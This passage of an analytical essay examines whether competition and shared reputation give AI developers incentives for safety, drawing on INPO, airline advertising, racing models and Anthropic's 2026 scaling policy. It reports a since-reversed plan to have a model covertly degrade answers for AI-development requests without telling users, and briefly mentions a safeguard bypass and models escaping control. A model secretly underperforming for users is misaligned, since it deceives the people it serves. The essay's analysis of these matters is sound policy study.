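The Deepwater Horizon commission gives INPO part of the credit for a large fall in emergency reactor shutdowns since the 1980s, but it's hard to say how much INPO contributed because the NRC was inspecting the same plants. *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022) describes how the industry resisted government inspection of its plant management and how the NRC deferred to INPO in the mid-1980s. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has asked whether inspectors paid by the industry can be impartial. Both criticisms suggest that INPO served partly to keep the government out, though its inspections may still have been useful.

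### The reputation commons

A commons is a resource that many people use and nobody owns, such as a fishing ground. A boat that overfishes keeps its whole catch, while all the boats share the damage to the stock. In 2002 King, Lenox and Barnett argued that an industry's reputation can be a commons too. Barnett and King summarize that this happens when people can't judge one company's conduct separately from its rivals'. A careless company then keeps the money it saves on safety, while the whole industry's reputation suffers.

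A crisis can create such a commons or make it worse. After the oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, an executive at the oil company Amoco complained that his firm had been doing fine until the public "painted" it "with the same brush" as Exxon. Chemical company managers made much the same complaint after Bhopal.

*Banks' Reputation Commons* describes a study of American brewing which found that when one state banned alcohol, breweries multiplied in neighbouring states, presumably to serve its drinkers. But when too many places nearby had bans, the number of local breweries fell, because brewing itself was losing legitimacy. An AI developer might likewise gain customers after a rival's first accident but lose them if accidents continued.

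*Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies* (Fauchart and Cowan, 2014) studies European chlorine makers who tried to restore their reputation together after critics accused them of being unsafe. It treats an industry's reputation as a "weak link" good, meaning it depends on the worst contributor. If that's right, Anthropic can't raise the reputation of AI much by being even more careful while a less careful company remains in the industry. It would do better to spend the money on helping that company become more careful.

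### Which conditions hold for AI

It is easier for companies to inspect one another when there are few of them. INPO had 26 member operators in 2010, and there are fewer frontier AI developers than that, but some of them are Chinese and an American inspection body would have little power over them. Inspection is also easier when the companies don't compete. Most American utilities in 1979 sold power at regulated prices in their own territories, so an engineer who helped another utility's plant wasn't helping a competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same contracts. The Deepwater Horizon commission worried that oil companies would refuse to show inspectors their proprietary technology, and AI developers have at least as much to keep secret.

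Outside enforcement is weaker in AI than in nuclear power. INPO can report a dangerous plant to the NRC, which can close it. The White House's demands for outside audits and approval before release are recent, whereas the NRC has decades of experience. AI has no equivalent of the nuclear insurer, and Anthropic doubts that insurers could cover a catastrophic accident.

A reputation commons also requires that outsiders can't tell companies apart on safety. That is true of precautions against catastrophe but less true of product safety, which buyers can test. So a chatbot that insults shoppers would probably damage its own developer's reputation most, whereas a model that escaped its developer's control would raise doubts about every developer's models.

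### Why airlines don't advertise that they are safer

Airlines share a fragile reputation for safety, and they have protected it by saying as little as possible about the subject. Gioino (2026), in the Fortune article *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, draws on the historian Richard Popp's research into airline advertising. By the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because these might remind people of crashes. An airline that claimed to crash less often than its rivals would break the same rules by reminding passengers that its own planes can crash.

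Pan Am broke the taboo in the 1980s, when it advertised its own security in response to hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. Glen Winn, an aviation security expert whom Gioino cites, says the bombing finally persuaded the whole industry to stop using the word "safe" in its marketing.

Gioino thinks Amodei is making Pan Am's mistake. In her view, associating Anthropic with safety implies that AI is unsafe, and the public may conclude that Anthropic's AI is unsafe too. She describes an Anthropic television advertisement that showed a burning house, a crowd being scanned by facial recognition and rows of tombstones while a voice asked questions such as whether AI can be trusted. Altman said he had thought it was satire. Gioino accepts that the warnings impress engineers, investors and enterprise customers,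 so they could win Anthropic business customers while making the public more hostile to every developer.

She also cites surveys showing that the public distrusts AI. In a Gallup poll, nearly half of adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good. But the polls don't show that Amodei's warnings caused the distrust. He blames the industry for not yet delivering enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases, and people also have other reasons to dislike AI, such as fear for their jobs.

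The airline comparison has limits too. Airlines can keep quiet about safety because regulators hold them all to a high standard, so passengers mostly take it for granted. AI customers can't do that yet. Car makers, who also sell a product that can kill its users, advertise their crash-test results, probably because independent tests let buyers compare cars. Amodei's warnings also aren't only marketing. If he is right about the dangers, governments need to hear about them, even if that costs his industry some sales.

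### Leaving the cost to others

The main weakness of the shared-fate view is that it gives each developer a reason to want safety across the industry but not necessarily a reason to invest in its own. If a rival's accident harms a developer equally whether or not the developer was careful, the prospect of that accident can't influence its choice. In the table above, a loss of 1 from the rival's accident would turn the 2 and the 4 in the right-hand column into 1 and 3, and cutting corners would still be better by 2. The developer may even take less care, expecting its competitors' precautions to protect the industry's reputation. *The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2016) finds this temptation in a model of firms that share a brand name. It also finds exceptions, including one when the group's reputation starts low and quality control is the main concern. AI's reputation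 is low enough, but its developers don't share a brand, so the exception may not apply to them.

Defenders of the view reply that companies can inspect one another and punish those that don't do their share. *Sustaining Group Reputation*, which describes a laboratory experiment on trade between strangers, identifies sharing information and punishing members as two ways that a group, but not an individual, can uphold its reputation. INPO does both. A chief executive who cuts the maintenance budget can expect a bad grade, an awkward meeting with his peers and a larger insurance bill, so he no longer saves money by leaving the cost to others.

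The chemical industry's record is less encouraging. After Bhopal it set up Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental standards, which at first had no independent check on whether members followed the rules. Early studies found that members cut their pollution no faster than other companies. Even so, Andrew King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, written for the Tuck School of Business, reports research suggesting that the programme raised chemical companies' share prices by calming public fears. A programme that reassures the public without making plants safer removes the pressure to improve them. King also reports later evidence that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic chemicals.

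Askell and colleagues suggest that INPO did better because it had an agreement with a regulator that could monitor it and impose real penalties. Self-regulation without monitoring and penalties also failed in American finance. In 2004 the SEC began a voluntary programme that left large investment banks to assess their own risks, and the SEC's chairman ended it during the 2008 crisis, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Antitrust law also limits how far competing AI developers can act together to punish one of their number.

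A developer that sells itself on safety would also lose something by copying INPO. INPO shares its grades with operators and the insurer but doesn't publish them, which makes it easier for operators to be honest with their inspectors. If AI developers adopted this rule, Anthropic couldn't show its grades to customers, so it would give up some of the competition effect to reduce the contagion effect.

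## The case that neither incentive reaches the gravest risks

Even a developer that takes shared fate seriously can lose no more than its own business in an accident. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of an accident that would bankrupt it and do $20 trillion of damage to everyone else. The risk costs the owners an average of $2 billion a year and everyone else $20 billion. A precaution that removed the risk for $5 billion a year would save the world far more than it cost, but the owners would lose money on it.

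That gap would close only if customers paid a careful developer much more, or if rivals pressured it into being careful. Sceptics doubt that either will happen. Customers can't see the precautions that matter most, a developer in a close race risks falling behind if it slows down, and a company convinced of its own good intentions can justify much of what helps its business as good for safety.

### Paying for safety that nobody can see

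George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses used cars to explain how hidden quality can ruin a market. Suppose half the used cars for sale are good and half are lemons. A good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner, while a lemon is worth $4,000 to a buyer and $3,000 to its owner. Owners know which kind they have, but buyers can't tell, so a buyer will pay no more than the average of $7,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. Once buyers realise this, they offer only $4,000, and only lemons are sold, even though every good car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

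Two developers may publish similar safety frameworks, yet one delays each release by two months to test for dangerous abilities while the other tests for a week. Customers who can't tell the difference will pay both the same, so the careful developer earns nothing extra for its delay. Owners of good used cars are driven out of a market where buyers can't judge quality, but the careful developer can stay, keep its framework and do less to honour it.

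AI is a harder case than used cars, because someone who buys a lemon finds out within months and can warn other people or claim on a warranty. Precautions against catastrophe are a credence good, meaning that customers may never find out how good they are. Suppose a careless developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careful one has a 0.1% chance. After ten years, the careless developer would have about a 90% chance of a clean record, compared with about 99% for the careful one. Customers can therefore learn very little from a clean record, and a catastrophe might be their first strong evidence that a developer was careless.

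Even a diligent reader can't learn much about developers' safety by comparing their frameworks. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, set thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that OpenAI and Google both treat hacking as a core test. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which came out in June, has a chapter of hacking tests. The two are versions of one model, and Anthropic gave Fable 5, the public version, filters that pass hacking requests to an older, weaker model. A customer who compared only the frameworks might wrongly conclude that Anthropic had stopped worrying about hacking, and another developer's framework could just as easily make that developer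 look more careful than it is.

Version 3.0 also requires outsiders to trust Anthropic's judgement more than earlier versions did. The earlier versions listed specific controls for each level of danger. Anthropic found fixed lists too rigid for future models and now prefers that a developer make a "strong argument" that its models are safe enough. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic will decide whether its own argument is strong, and he would trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI even less to judge their own arguments.

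Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company and may publish criticism. But it guarantees a review only when a risk report covers a highly capable model and omits information that outsiders would need, and Anthropic judges whether a report meets those conditions.

The best evidence against the lemons argument is that Anthropic discloses much that a seller of lemons would hide. It reports in the system card that Mythos 5 can probably speed up expert teams developing new biological weapons, and admits that the decision to place the model below its threshold for such weapons was much less clear than for earlier models. Experts can use these admissions to press the company, but they are less useful to a retailer choosing a chatbot. Warning that a model is dangerous also advertises that it is powerful.

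### Why the leader of a race cuts corners

Even if customers could see a developer's precautions, competition from a close rival might lead the developer to cut them. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this problem. In the model, several teams race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety, and the fastest team wins.

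The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.4 causes a disaster 60% of the time. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If there isn't, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much teams mind losing to each other. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

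Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, its rival can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which gives the rival an average payoff of about s − Δ. If the rival lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e) on average. It therefore prefers to overtake when

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or equivalently s > Δ/e

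A developer with a lead of Δ can't choose a safety level above Δ/e without losing the race. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, its safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster is still 60%. With the same lead, the developer can take every precaution only if e is 0.2 or less.

The teams in this model are neither stupid nor reckless. Their shared fate is as strong as it could be, because every team loses everything in a disaster, yet they still cut corners. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams or more enmity between them can raise the danger. More surprisingly, so can information about capabilities. Publishing an AI system's test scores helps customers compare products, but it also shows rivals how close the race is.

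The model probably overstates how desperate the race is, because it assumes a single finish line and one winner. Real developers release new models every few months, so a company that is behind can take the lead within months. The model fits best if one developer could gain a lasting advantage, for example by using AI to speed up its own research so much that no one could catch up.

### An experiment on racing

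*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. The study recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies. Han had funding from the Future of Life Institute, which also publishes the AI Safety Index.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately, earning 2.4 rather than 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 rather than 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company in front won a 100-unit prize, or the two split it if they tied. A winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out its earnings. The risk of a setback rose with the share of rounds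 in which the company had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In the 90% group, two players who always chose Unsafe would tie and keep about 5 units of the prize each on average, compared with 50 if both always chose Safe. Players in this group still chose Unsafe often. The researchers had predicted that people facing a 90% risk would be more careful than those facing a 60% risk, and that each person's general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, did choose Unsafe more often than the other two groups, so the size of the risk had some influence.

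The opponent's behaviour seemed to matter more. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing it next were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is much weaker. In the two most detailed models, players who were ahead after both sides had chosen Safe were less likely to switch to Unsafe. This effect was statistically significant at the usual threshold of p < 0.05 in one model (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). In simpler models, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

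The experiment supports the sceptics' claim that cutting corners spreads from one competitor to another. But players were also more likely to return to Safe after their rival had chosen it, which is roughly what supporters of a race to the top hope for. The experiment did not test either commercial incentive, because no customers could leave a careless company and a setback hurt only the company that suffered it.

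### Anthropic's case against pausing alone

Under its earlier policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

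The difference between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it plans to do itself is largest for AI that could do the work of top research teams. It recommends that any developer with such a system show that even users backed by the most powerful governments couldn't use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep central records of its AI development, test its models systematically and publish the results. These measures are substantial, but Anthropic doesn't promise that they will be enough.

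Anthropic blames a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical newsletter essay from techtrenches.dev. Anthropic accepts in the policy that this situation hadn't yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before keeping it would have required pausing alone.

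Anthropic replaced the promise with three commitments that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has strong safety measures | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds them |
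| A competitor has a significantly better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

In the top row of the table, Anthropic will be as careful as its lead allows, which resembles the result in *Racing to the Precipice*. The table has no row for the case where a strong competitor has weak safety measures and Anthropic has no significant lead. Mowshowitz thinks that is the most likely situation, and in the paper's model a small lead is also the most dangerous.

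But the same model offers an argument against Anthropic's defence. If the second-placed team drops out, the leader's lead over the next team grows, so the leader has more room for safety. Anthropic reaches the opposite conclusion because it assumes that developers differ in how much they care about safety, whereas in the model they all care equally. A lone pause would help if the remaining companies used the extra time to test their models and backfire if they used it to get further ahead. Anthropic warns only that a lone pause "could" make the world less safe, and it is hard to see how anyone could be sure.

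OpenAI took a different approach in 2018, when it promised to stand aside for a safety-conscious rival. Keeping that promise would have left fewer companies in the race, but it applied only if OpenAI judged the rival to be safety-conscious. If every company instead waits for the others to pause, none will stop, even if all would prefer to.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic put more pressure on other developers when it bound itself without waiting for them, and he worries that it will stop maintaining the practical ability to pause. The essay on techtrenches.dev accepts Anthropic's logic and finds that more alarming than hypocrisy would have been, because Anthropic could drop the industry's strictest promise without lying. That seems right, because if the company with the strongest commercial reason to keep such a promise concluded that it couldn't, competition on safety is unlikely to persuade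 the others to make one.

### When the company's success counts as safety

In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, an essay in his business newsletter Stratechery, Thompson (2026) argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively and even to challenge the US government. He has some sympathy for cynics who think Anthropic's warnings are marketing. But he finds its actions understandable for a company in its position, and thinks it is unusual in how it justifies them.

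Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars building their models. Competitors, mostly Chinese, then imitate those models through distillation, training a cheaper model on an expensive one's answers. Any company in that position would try to protect its lead, and Anthropic can do so while believing that it is protecting the world.

Sincerity doesn't answer this criticism and may make the problem worse. A cynical company knows when it is trading safety for money, but a company that thinks the world is safer when it is winning may not notice. Anthropic's defence of its new policy depends on such a belief, that the world would be less safe if careful developers like Anthropic fell behind.

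Anthropic announced a policy in June 2026 that tested the criticism. One paragraph of the 319-page system card for Fable 5 concerned customers who were building advanced AI themselves. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quoted the original wording. Anthropic would limit Fable 5's effectiveness on requests such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. Fable 5 would still answer, but hidden changes to the prompt or the model would make its answers worse without users knowing. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

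Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he wrote it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. His charge concerns the policy's effect on the credibility of AI safety and doesn't show what Anthropic intended. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while hindering anyone else who tried. In a newsletter quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), Thompson described the policy as an "understandable business decision to cut off would-be competitors", whereas Anthropic's supporters saw it as a regrettable safety decision.

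Anthropic apologised and reversed the secrecy within about a day of the release, telling Fortune that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Under the revised system card of 11 June, requests of this kind in Anthropic's apps go to an older model and the user gets a notice. By default, software that connects directly to Fable 5 gets a refusal with a reason. The restriction remains because, Anthropic says, Fable 5 could speed up other developers who build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. Anthropic adds that its terms of service already ban customers from using Claude to develop competing models. OpenAI's terms have long contained a similar ban.

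Anthropic's reason would justify limiting careless developers, but the filters screen requests regardless of how careful the customer is. For biology, Anthropic is setting up a programme that gives vetted users access to abilities it blocks for everyone else. Offering the same kind of access to rival developers with good safeguards would be strong evidence that safety was the main motive. The current policy is roughly what either motive would produce, so an outsider can't tell which was decisive.

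Thompson's example of Anthropic challenging the government comes from the same month. Soon after Fable 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently because someone had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to comply, but disputed the order. Thompson asks why a company that warns about its own models would fight a government that was acting on the warning. Anthropic replied that the bypass had revealed only a few minor security flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. If that is true, it is a fair answer, because a company can want oversight and still object to a particular order.

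### Rules that large companies can afford

Safety rules can also protect big companies from smaller competitors, because much of the cost of complying is the same whatever a company's size. A testing and reporting programme that costs $20 million a year takes 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% at one that earns $100 million.

After Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller AI developer Cohere, said the proposals looked like a disguised anti-competitive scheme that would let dominant companies write the safety standards (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Gomez competes with those companies, so he has a commercial reason to say so. An analyst quoted by the Associated Press similarly said the leading companies were using safety to build a "moat". Amodei had also asked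 for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that developers could discuss safety. Critics of the plan for an industry standards body worry that it could exclude small and open-source developers.

Anthropic's February policy anticipated part of this objection. It says that whoever decides which developers must justify their models' safety should try to spare smaller ones unnecessary work. According to Mills, OpenAI argued in September that international standards would reduce fragmentation in safety testing. Common standards could help small companies that would otherwise face different rules in every country, but who should write them is still an open question.

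An exemption for small companies wouldn't help developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic thinks any developer whose model could help an amateur make a biological weapon should show that its safeguards would stop misuse and theft. Mowshowitz points out that this is presumably impossible for an open-weight model, because its developer can't monitor how people use it. The rule would therefore remove some of Anthropic's cheapest competition. It would also address a real danger, and the benefit to Anthropic is no reason to doubt that the danger exists.

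Critics also accuse Anthropic of wanting rules that are too weak. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes a leaked Anthropic draft bill that would have overridden much of state AI law. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complained that the bill would also make it extremely hard for the federal government to block an AI system. A company that wanted regulation mainly as a barrier to competitors would have little reason to protect those competitors from federal intervention. The bill looks more like an attempt to get a single set of rules that Anthropic could accept.

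Amodei answered Calvin with a list of decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money, and Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial. Some of these decisions are weak evidence against the charge of self-interest. Anthropic's support for export controls, for example, also holds back its Chinese competitors. The dispute with the US military over surveillance and autonomous weapons is better evidence, because Anthropic lost a very large customer and its rivals were free to take the work.

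## When a rival's accident helps and when it hurts: a worked model

When Anthropic lost the US military's business, its rivals could take over the work without losing customers of their own. An accident at Anthropic could have won its rivals some customers and driven others away. A simple formula shows what determines whether a rival gains overall.

Call the developer that has the accident *j* and its competitor *i*. Then

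net effect on *i* = a × b × Rj − c × Ri − K

Here Rj and Ri are the two developers' yearly revenues, and

- *a* is the share of *j*'s business that leaves,
- *b* is the part of that departing business that goes to *i*,
- *c* is the share of its own business that *i* loses, and
- *K* is what new rules and delays cost *i*.

The competition effect is a × b × Rj, and the contagion effect is c × Ri + K. The formula and its numbers are made up for illustration and are not estimates.

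### Three accidents

Suppose both developers earn $100 billion a year. In a minor accident, *j*'s chatbots might spend a week inventing refund policies for the shops that use them. In a moderate one, *j* might leak confidential files belonging to thousands of businesses. In a severe one, an AI agent running on *j*'s model might cause a blackout that kills people. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

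| | Minor | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of *j*'s business that leaves (*a*) | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Part of it that goes to *i* (*b*) | 60% | 50% | 25% |
| Share of its own business that *i* loses (*c*) | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| Cost to *i* of new rules and delays (*K*) | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Business that *i* wins from *j* | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Business that *i* loses | 1 | 10 | 30 |
| Net effect on *i* | +5 | 0 | −40 |

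The severe accident drives twice as much business away from *j* as the moderate one does. But *i* wins $10 billion either way, because after a severe accident more of the departing customers give up on AI instead of looking for another supplier. Whether *i* benefits therefore depends more on what governments and *i*'s own customers do than on how many customers leave *j*.

### A market leader and a small challenger

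In the same moderate accident, a competitor that earns only $20 billion a year still wins $10 billion from *j* but loses $2 billion, or 10% of its own business. It ends up $8 billion ahead, a gain of 40% of its yearly revenue, while an equal-sized competitor breaks even.

If the small challenger has the accident instead, the leader gains $2 billion but loses $10 billion of its own business, a net loss of $8 billion. The leader therefore has more reason than the challenger to want common safety standards, even if both care equally about safety.

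The challenger's gain may be smaller in practice, because it would have to grow by half to take on $10 billion of new business and might not have enough computing capacity. If it could serve only 20% of the customers leaving *j*, its net gain would fall to $2 billion.

The challenger's position after a severe accident depends on how the cost of new rules varies with a company's size. Before counting those rules, the challenger would win $10 billion and lose $6 billion, for a net gain of $4 billion. If the rules cost it a fifth of its revenue, the same share the larger competitor pays, it breaks even. If they cost every developer the same $20 billion, it loses $16 billion, which is most of a year's revenue.

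### Paying for a rival's safety

The same figures give the most that *i* should pay to make *j* safer. Cutting *j*'s yearly risk of the severe accident by one percentage point, say from 3% to 2%, saves *i* an average of $0.4 billion (1% of $40 billion). In the moderate case, a one-point cut in risk saves *i* nothing. In the minor case, it costs *i* an average of $0.05 billion in customers it would have won.

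To make *j* safer, *i* could share a security fix or pay for joint research. But *j* might respond by cutting its own safety budget, and *i* could spend the money on its own safety instead. A severe accident at *i* would cost it $60 billion if it lost 40% of its business and paid $20 billion for new rules, so reducing its own risk by one percentage point is worth $0.6 billion. Helping *j* is the better use of *i*'s money only if reducing *j*'s risk by a point costs less than two-thirds as much as reducing *i*'s own. That could well be true if *j* has neglected the cheapest precautions.

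### What the developer at fault will spend

A developer's own incentive to prevent its accidents may be stronger or weaker than is best for the two companies together. The next table assumes that *j* also pays $20 billion for new rules after a severe accident. It leaves out fines and compensation, which would add to *j*'s loss. Figures are again in billions of dollars.

| | Minor | Moderate | Severe |
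|---|---|---|---|
| *j*'s own loss | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Net effect on *i* | +5 | 0 | −40 |
| Loss to the two together | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Value to *j* of cutting its risk by one point | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Value to the two together | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

After a minor accident, *i* gains half of what *j* loses. So *j* would pay up to $0.10 billion to remove a point of risk, although removing it is worth only $0.05 billion to the two companies together. With the severe accident, *j* spends too little on reducing risk because it has no reason to count the $40 billion that *i* would lose.

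If the two developers could agree on how much to spend, they would therefore spend more on preventing severe accidents and less on preventing minor ones. This matters for the antitrust exemption that Amodei wants, because an agreement about blackouts could protect the public, but one about chatbot errors could let both companies spend less on preventing them.

Economists call the excess in the minor case "business stealing". *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2016) models companies that decide how safe to make a product before deciding how much to sell, as a car maker has to develop an airbag before installing it. When one company makes its product safer, its rivals sell less, which gives each company a reason for safety that a monopolist wouldn't have.

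The two companies can spend more on safety than is best for them without spending too much overall, because customers also benefit from safer products. In Daughety and Reinganum's model, two competing companies never make their products safer than a planner who also cared about customers would want. Companies can overshoot only if there are at least three of them and their products are close substitutes. Adding companies can also reduce safety, because each has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of a safer design.

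Frontier developers often supply competing businesses, which may have stronger incentives to invest in safety than the developers do. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies several companies, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for their customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. An agency that makes its chatbot safer cuts its own costs and takes sales from the others, so the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits.

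The developer in Tsoy's model may spend too little on safety because it bargains with each agency over the fee and receives only part of what its safety work is worth to the agencies. Suppose extra safety training would cost the developer $3 million and save the agencies $5 million. If bargaining gives the developer half of that saving, or $2.5 million, it skips the training. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum for safety would raise spending, though a strict one might drive the developer out of the market. The model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes. Its main version has only one developer, so it doesn't cover how developers respond to one another's accidents.

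### Harm to outsiders

So far the arithmetic has covered only the two developers' money, but much of the harm may fall on people who buy from neither. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies also have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is spread thinly, arrives late or is hard to trace to its source.

If the blackout in the severe case did $500 billion of damage to outsiders, each percentage point of risk removed would be worth $5 billion to them and $1 billion to the two developers, but *j* would still pay no more than $0.6 billion for it. In the minor case, *j*'s incentive would be exactly right if each accident did $5 billion of damage to people who buy from neither company, and *j* would spend too little if the damage were greater.

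### Why sharing a reputation invites free-riding

A developer that shares a reputation with its rivals is still hurt by its own accidents, so it has some reason to be careful. Baniak and Grajzl (2012), in *Equilibrium and Welfare in a Model of Torts with Industry Reputation Effects*, work out how strong that reason is. In their model, each company can pay for a precaution that prevents its own accidents. An accident at any company hurts them all, and each further accident does more damage than the last.

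Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance of an accident in a year unless it takes a precaution. The precaution costs $1.25 billion, after subtracting the compensation it would save the developer. The year's first accident costs every developer $10 billion, the second costs them each another $20 billion, the third another $30 billion, and so on.

If all four of its rivals are careful, a developer saves an average of $1 billion by taking the precaution, which is less than the precaution costs, so it doesn't take it. The saving grows by $0.1 billion for each careless rival, because the developer's own accident would then be more likely to come on top of someone else's. With two careless rivals it saves $1.2 billion, which is still less than the cost, but with three it saves $1.3 billion, which is more. The industry settles with three careless developers and two careful ones, and none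 of them would gain by changing. Yet each precaution would save the five developers at least $5 billion in total.

Shared fate would be strong enough to make all five developers take the precaution if the first accident cost each of them more than $12.5 billion. Baniak and Grajzl find that it can also lead companies to pay for precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent. Their model has no competition effect, because a company can't win its rivals' customers.

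In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) applies similar reasoning to frontier developers and expects free-riding to make them much less careful than they should be. Trout suggests compulsory insurance for catastrophes, ideally from an insurer that the developers own jointly, as nuclear operators do. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though the company didn't fund the research.

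Competing on safety avoids free-riding only for safety that buyers can see, because a careful developer then wins customers that its careless rivals lose.

Trout thinks individuals can judge the everyday reliability of chatbots fairly well from public tests and reviews, but businesses find it harder to foresee what will happen when they use AI widely. That is awkward for Anthropic, which sells safety mainly to businesses. A developer that cared only about sales would spend its next safety dollar on resisting prompt injection, which a customer can test. Its last priority would be checking whether a model is deceiving its overseers.

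### What decides whether a rival gains

A rival *i* gains from *j*'s accident when a × b × Rj is greater than c × Ri + K. If the two developers are the same size and there are no new rules, *i* gains only when the share of *j*'s customers who move to *i* exceeds the share of *i*'s customers who leave.

Severe AI accidents usually hurt the responsible developer's competitors too. Customers annoyed by a chatbot that misquotes a shop's refund policy look for a better one, and governments rarely write new rules in response. But if AI causes a deadly blackout, frightened customers may stop using AI for a while, and governments could delay every developer's next release.

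Similarity between products can help or hurt a developer when its rival has an accident. If two models do the same job, customers can easily replace one with the other, which raises *b*. If the two could also fail in the same way, customers have reason to distrust both, which raises *c*. Two airlines that fly the same route on different types of aircraft are similar only in the first sense, so a fault in one airline's aircraft sends passengers to the other. If both fly the same type, regulators may ground both fleets.

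In a study of car recalls summarised by the American Marketing Association (2017), bad news about one car was more likely to hurt others from the same country or with the same nameplate. Fang, Astvansh and colleagues (2024) note that after a recall, the maker of a competing product may not know whether buyers will think better or worse of its own brand. AI developers will often face the same uncertainty after a rival's accident, although a leak caused by one company's sloppy passwords should send customers to its rivals.

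Easier switching raises *a*. A bank that already uses both Claude and ChatGPT can move work between them in a day, but one that relies on *j* alone may stay even after a bad accident. Easier switching also lets *i*'s customers leave, but only if they have somewhere else to go. A software company can replace one AI supplier much more easily than it can do without AI, so customers who depend on the technology keep *c* low. Baniak and Grajzl cite research suggesting that concentrated industries, and those whose products the public rarely sees, are less exposed to boycotts. There are few frontier developers, and much of their work happens inside other companies' products, so they may be less vulnerable to boycotts than spinach growers.

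Visible differences in care raise *b* and lower *c* for the more careful company. In the moderate case, if buyers know *i* is more careful, *b* might rise to 70% and *c* fall to 4%, and *i* would gain $10 billion. If buyers can't tell the two companies apart, *b* might fall to 30% and *c* rise to 15%, and *i* would lose $9 billion. Buyers need to know about the difference before the accident, because few will believe a company that first explains its precautions the day after.

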